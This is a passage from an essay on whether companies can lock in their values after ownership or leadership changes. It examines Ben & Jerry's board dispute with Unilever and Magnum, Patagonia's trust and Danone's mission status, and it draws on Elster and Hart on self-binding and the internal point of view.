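The new law therefore lets directors protect a value but does little to stop them from abandoning it. A board that balances the interests and decides to sell to the highest bidder has probably also done its duty.

### Ben & Jerry's after the sale

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for its political campaigns. In April 2000 its board accepted an offer from the consumer goods group Unilever, which valued the offer at $326 million (Unilever, 2000). The merger agreement divided power between the two companies. Cohen later filed the agreement in court with the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022).

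Unilever took charge of finance and operations. It had final authority over the annual business plan, and it could appoint or dismiss the chief executive after consulting members of the board. A board of eleven had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it could veto new products or marketing that it reasonably thought would damage that integrity. Unilever chose only one director besides the chief executive. Seven independent directors nominated their own successors, and Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of the seven asked it to in writing.

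This design accounted for turnover by having each generation of directors choose the next. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes Ronald Soiefer, a lawyer for Unilever, as saying of the arrangement, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The memorandum also credits the board with saving a factory in Vermont and resisting cheaper ingredients, though it presents only one side of a lawsuit. Fortune (2025) reported that Greenfield, by then a severe critic of Unilever, still wrote that Ben & Jerry's had spoken out for more than twenty years under Unilever's ownership.

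But outsiders could enforce only some of the agreement's promises. Directors could go to court over the rules on appointing and removing them, and two named individuals could enforce a promise to keep paying a living wage. Only the parties themselves could enforce the clause on the social mission, and they were a Unilever subsidiary and Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever now owned.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Its parent company, Unilever, responded the next year by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, which would keep selling there. Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, according to Fortune (2022). A judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled that December, with Unilever promising to respect the board's responsibility for the mission.

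Fortune (2024) reported that the board sued again less than two years later, in November 2024, saying that Unilever had four times stopped Ben & Jerry's from publicly calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. The board later added that Unilever had blocked a post criticising Donald Trump and had forced out the chief executive, David Stever, for cooperating with the board. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said that Stever had resigned. Greenfield left in September 2025, after 47 years.

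That December, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum introduced a code of conduct and a nine-year limit on service for Ben & Jerry's directors, counting years already served. The limit ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The former directors call this a purge that broke the promise about removals. Magnum says it only updated Ben & Jerry's governance, in line with the merger agreement.

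In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. He threw out most of the claims about the social mission because he found that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors can still challenge the new rules on who may serve on the board (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Castel said the board's authority over the company and the limits on its power to sue were "in tension" (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026).

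Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it would replace its charitable foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the company had appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said it remained committed to its progressive values (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). In September, Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of fostering a toxic culture and steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called these claims part of a campaign to intimidate her over her support for Palestinian rights (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

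Ben & Jerry's has also kept campaigning. It asked customers that same month to help keep federal immigration agents out of schools (*Act Now to Protect Students*, 2026), and in November it urged them to press Congress for legal protections for trans people (*Take Action to Support Trans Rights*, 2026). Both subjects are contested in the United States, and a company that had given up its social mission would probably avoid them. The new directors have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, 2026).

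But these campaigns don't show what happens when the owner objects. The former directors say that Unilever blocked statements about Gaza and statements that named Trump, and Cohen worries about whether the company will still take controversial stands. If Ben & Jerry's now speaks out only when Magnum doesn't mind, it may still value social justice, but less than its owner's approval. The best evidence would be whether Ben & Jerry's published drafts that Magnum disliked.

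The contract kept the board largely independent for 25 years, whereas most buyers can quickly replace a board. A moral value is supposed to matter when it is expensive to uphold, and the contract failed, if it did fail, when the mission became expensive for the owner.

### Patagonia and Danone

Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, chose a stronger way to bind future leaders. In September 2022, he and his family gave away the outdoor clothing company, which was worth about $3 billion. A new trust received all the voting shares, which made up 2% of the total. The other 98% went to a nonprofit that fights climate change and receives the profits Patagonia doesn't reinvest. Because the trust elects the board and must approve changes to the charter, it can protect the company's purpose without suing an owner. The family helped guide the trust after the transfer, so the arrangement won't be fully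 tested until people who never worked with Chouinard run both the trust and the company.

Danone, the French food group, added social and environmental goals to its charter without changing its owners. In June 2020 its shareholders voted, with more than 99% of votes in favour, to make it a *société à mission*, a company with such goals in its charter and a committee to monitor them. Less than nine months later, after investors complained about poor returns, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change.

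The goals stayed in the charter after Faber left, and a company can keep a value while dismissing its most vocal advocate. His departure therefore doesn't prove, as critics claimed, that the company had no real commitment to its mission. The critics would be right if his successors had kept the goals only because nobody bothered to repeal them.

### Do locked-in companies behave differently?

Denmark has many foundation-owned companies, so most of the best research on them comes from there. In a 2018 study, Steen Thomsen and three colleagues found that these companies changed owners much less often than other Danish companies, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. In a 2017 paper, Christa Børsting and Thomsen found that they also had better reputations, paid their employees more and kept them longer.

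Companies owned by foundations might have kept their values, lasted as long and treated their staff as well under any other owner. A founder who gives a company to a foundation probably already cared about its long-term future, and may have hired people who felt the same. Founders also rarely give a foundation a failing business. Comparing each company before and after the transfer would help, although a founder might start changing the company years before giving it away.

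Foundation-owned companies seldom change their leaders. If that is why they are consistent, their record provides little evidence of whether a value can survive new ones. A better study would cover only the years after a new chief executive arrived, and compare how much conduct changed in foundation-owned companies and in others.

Foundation ownership does not guarantee good conduct either. A charitable foundation owns more than 90% of Bosch, the German engineering group. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise staff who had supplied software that carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions tests.

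Researchers know less about benefit corporations. Most of the American laws that created them require them to report publicly and regularly on the benefits they provide. When the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray checked a sample in 2015, fewer than one in ten had complied. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon later found that nearly 300 public benefit corporations had raised more than $2.5 billion from investors between 2013 and 2019. Investors may have come to accept companies with a mission, or they may have noticed that the status places few binding obligations on a company.

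Companies also choose whether to become benefit corporations, and one that already cares about its workers has more reason to do so. But a company with a bad reputation may want the label too, so we can't be sure which way self-selection biases a comparison with other companies.

### Whose value is it?

Suppose the lift maker's founders give a passengers' trust a share that lets it veto any change to the rule on faults. If the rule is still in force thirty years later, is safety the company's value, or are the founders still controlling the company after their deaths?

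In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster examined how people bind themselves. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. This took sophisticated agency, because he had to predict that his judgement would change, decide which judgement to trust, and act on that decision while he still could. Similarly, a company that locks in a value foresees that new leaders may be tempted to abandon it, and gives up some of its future freedom to guard against that. On this view, the lock is good evidence that the company judged safety to be important, because companies don't usually give up options without a reason.

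Elster came to doubt that the comparison applies to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others rather than themselves. The same seems true of the lift maker's founders, who are about to retire and will never have to turn away a customer because of the veto. Thomas Jefferson made a similar complaint in 1789, when he wrote that the earth belongs to the living and that laws should lapse after about nineteen years.

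A defender of corporate values can reply that the founders do bind other people, but the lift maker binds itself if it is the same company throughout. A critic who insists that only the founders' will is at work has to assume that the company has no will of its own, which is what the argument was meant to show. The reply is strongest if the company adopted the lock through its own procedures, after a debate among directors who expected to be bound by it. It is weaker if a sole owner signed the papers and told the board afterwards.

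Even so, binding itself shows only that the company valued safety when it accepted the restriction. A man who gives a friend his car keys before a party shows good judgement. If he spends the rest of the night demanding them back, the friend is keeping everyone safe, and the man is no longer acting out of concern for safety.

The missing element is what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), called the *internal* point of view towards a rule. People who take this view use the rule to guide their own conduct and to criticise those who break it. Others obey only because they expect trouble if they don't. Suppose everyone at the lift maker, from the directors to the apprentices, thinks the rule on faults is absurd and follows it only because the trust would step in. Passengers would be just as safe, but nobody in the company would treat danger to them as a reason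 to act, as Scheffler's account of valuing requires. The trust would be one more of the outside pressures that John Ladd called operating conditions.

Whether the trust is really outside the company depends on what it does. If it only reads proposals and vetoes some of them, it resembles a regulator. If its members visit the factory, listen to engineers and help choose the directors, it is arguably part of the company's decision-making structure. The company could then hold the value partly through its trustees, even under a chief executive who doesn't share it.

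A lock can also stop a company from acting on its value. The lift maker once had a good reason to relax its rule, because passengers were riding in older lifts with worse doors. A trust required to defend every word of the rule would have blocked the change and left those passengers in danger. The founders could instead protect the general aim of safety and leave the details to later boards, but a general aim is easier to evade because almost any decision can be described as safe.

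The Ben & Jerry's agreement took the flexible approach and put the board in charge of the mission's objectives "as they may evolve from time to time". This let later directors take up causes that the founders had not considered in 2000, but it also made it harder to tell whether a statement about Gaza carried out the old mission or added a new one. Directors who have to argue about this are at least reasoning from the company's value. A fixed list of approved causes would have left them less to argue about, but they could have followed it without caring about any of the causes.

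As with the engineers' bonus for reporting faults, the clearest evidence would come from removing the trust's veto. If the board still turns down profitable sales because of the rule, the value has become the company's own. If the board repeals the rule right away, the trust was probably the only thing keeping it in place.
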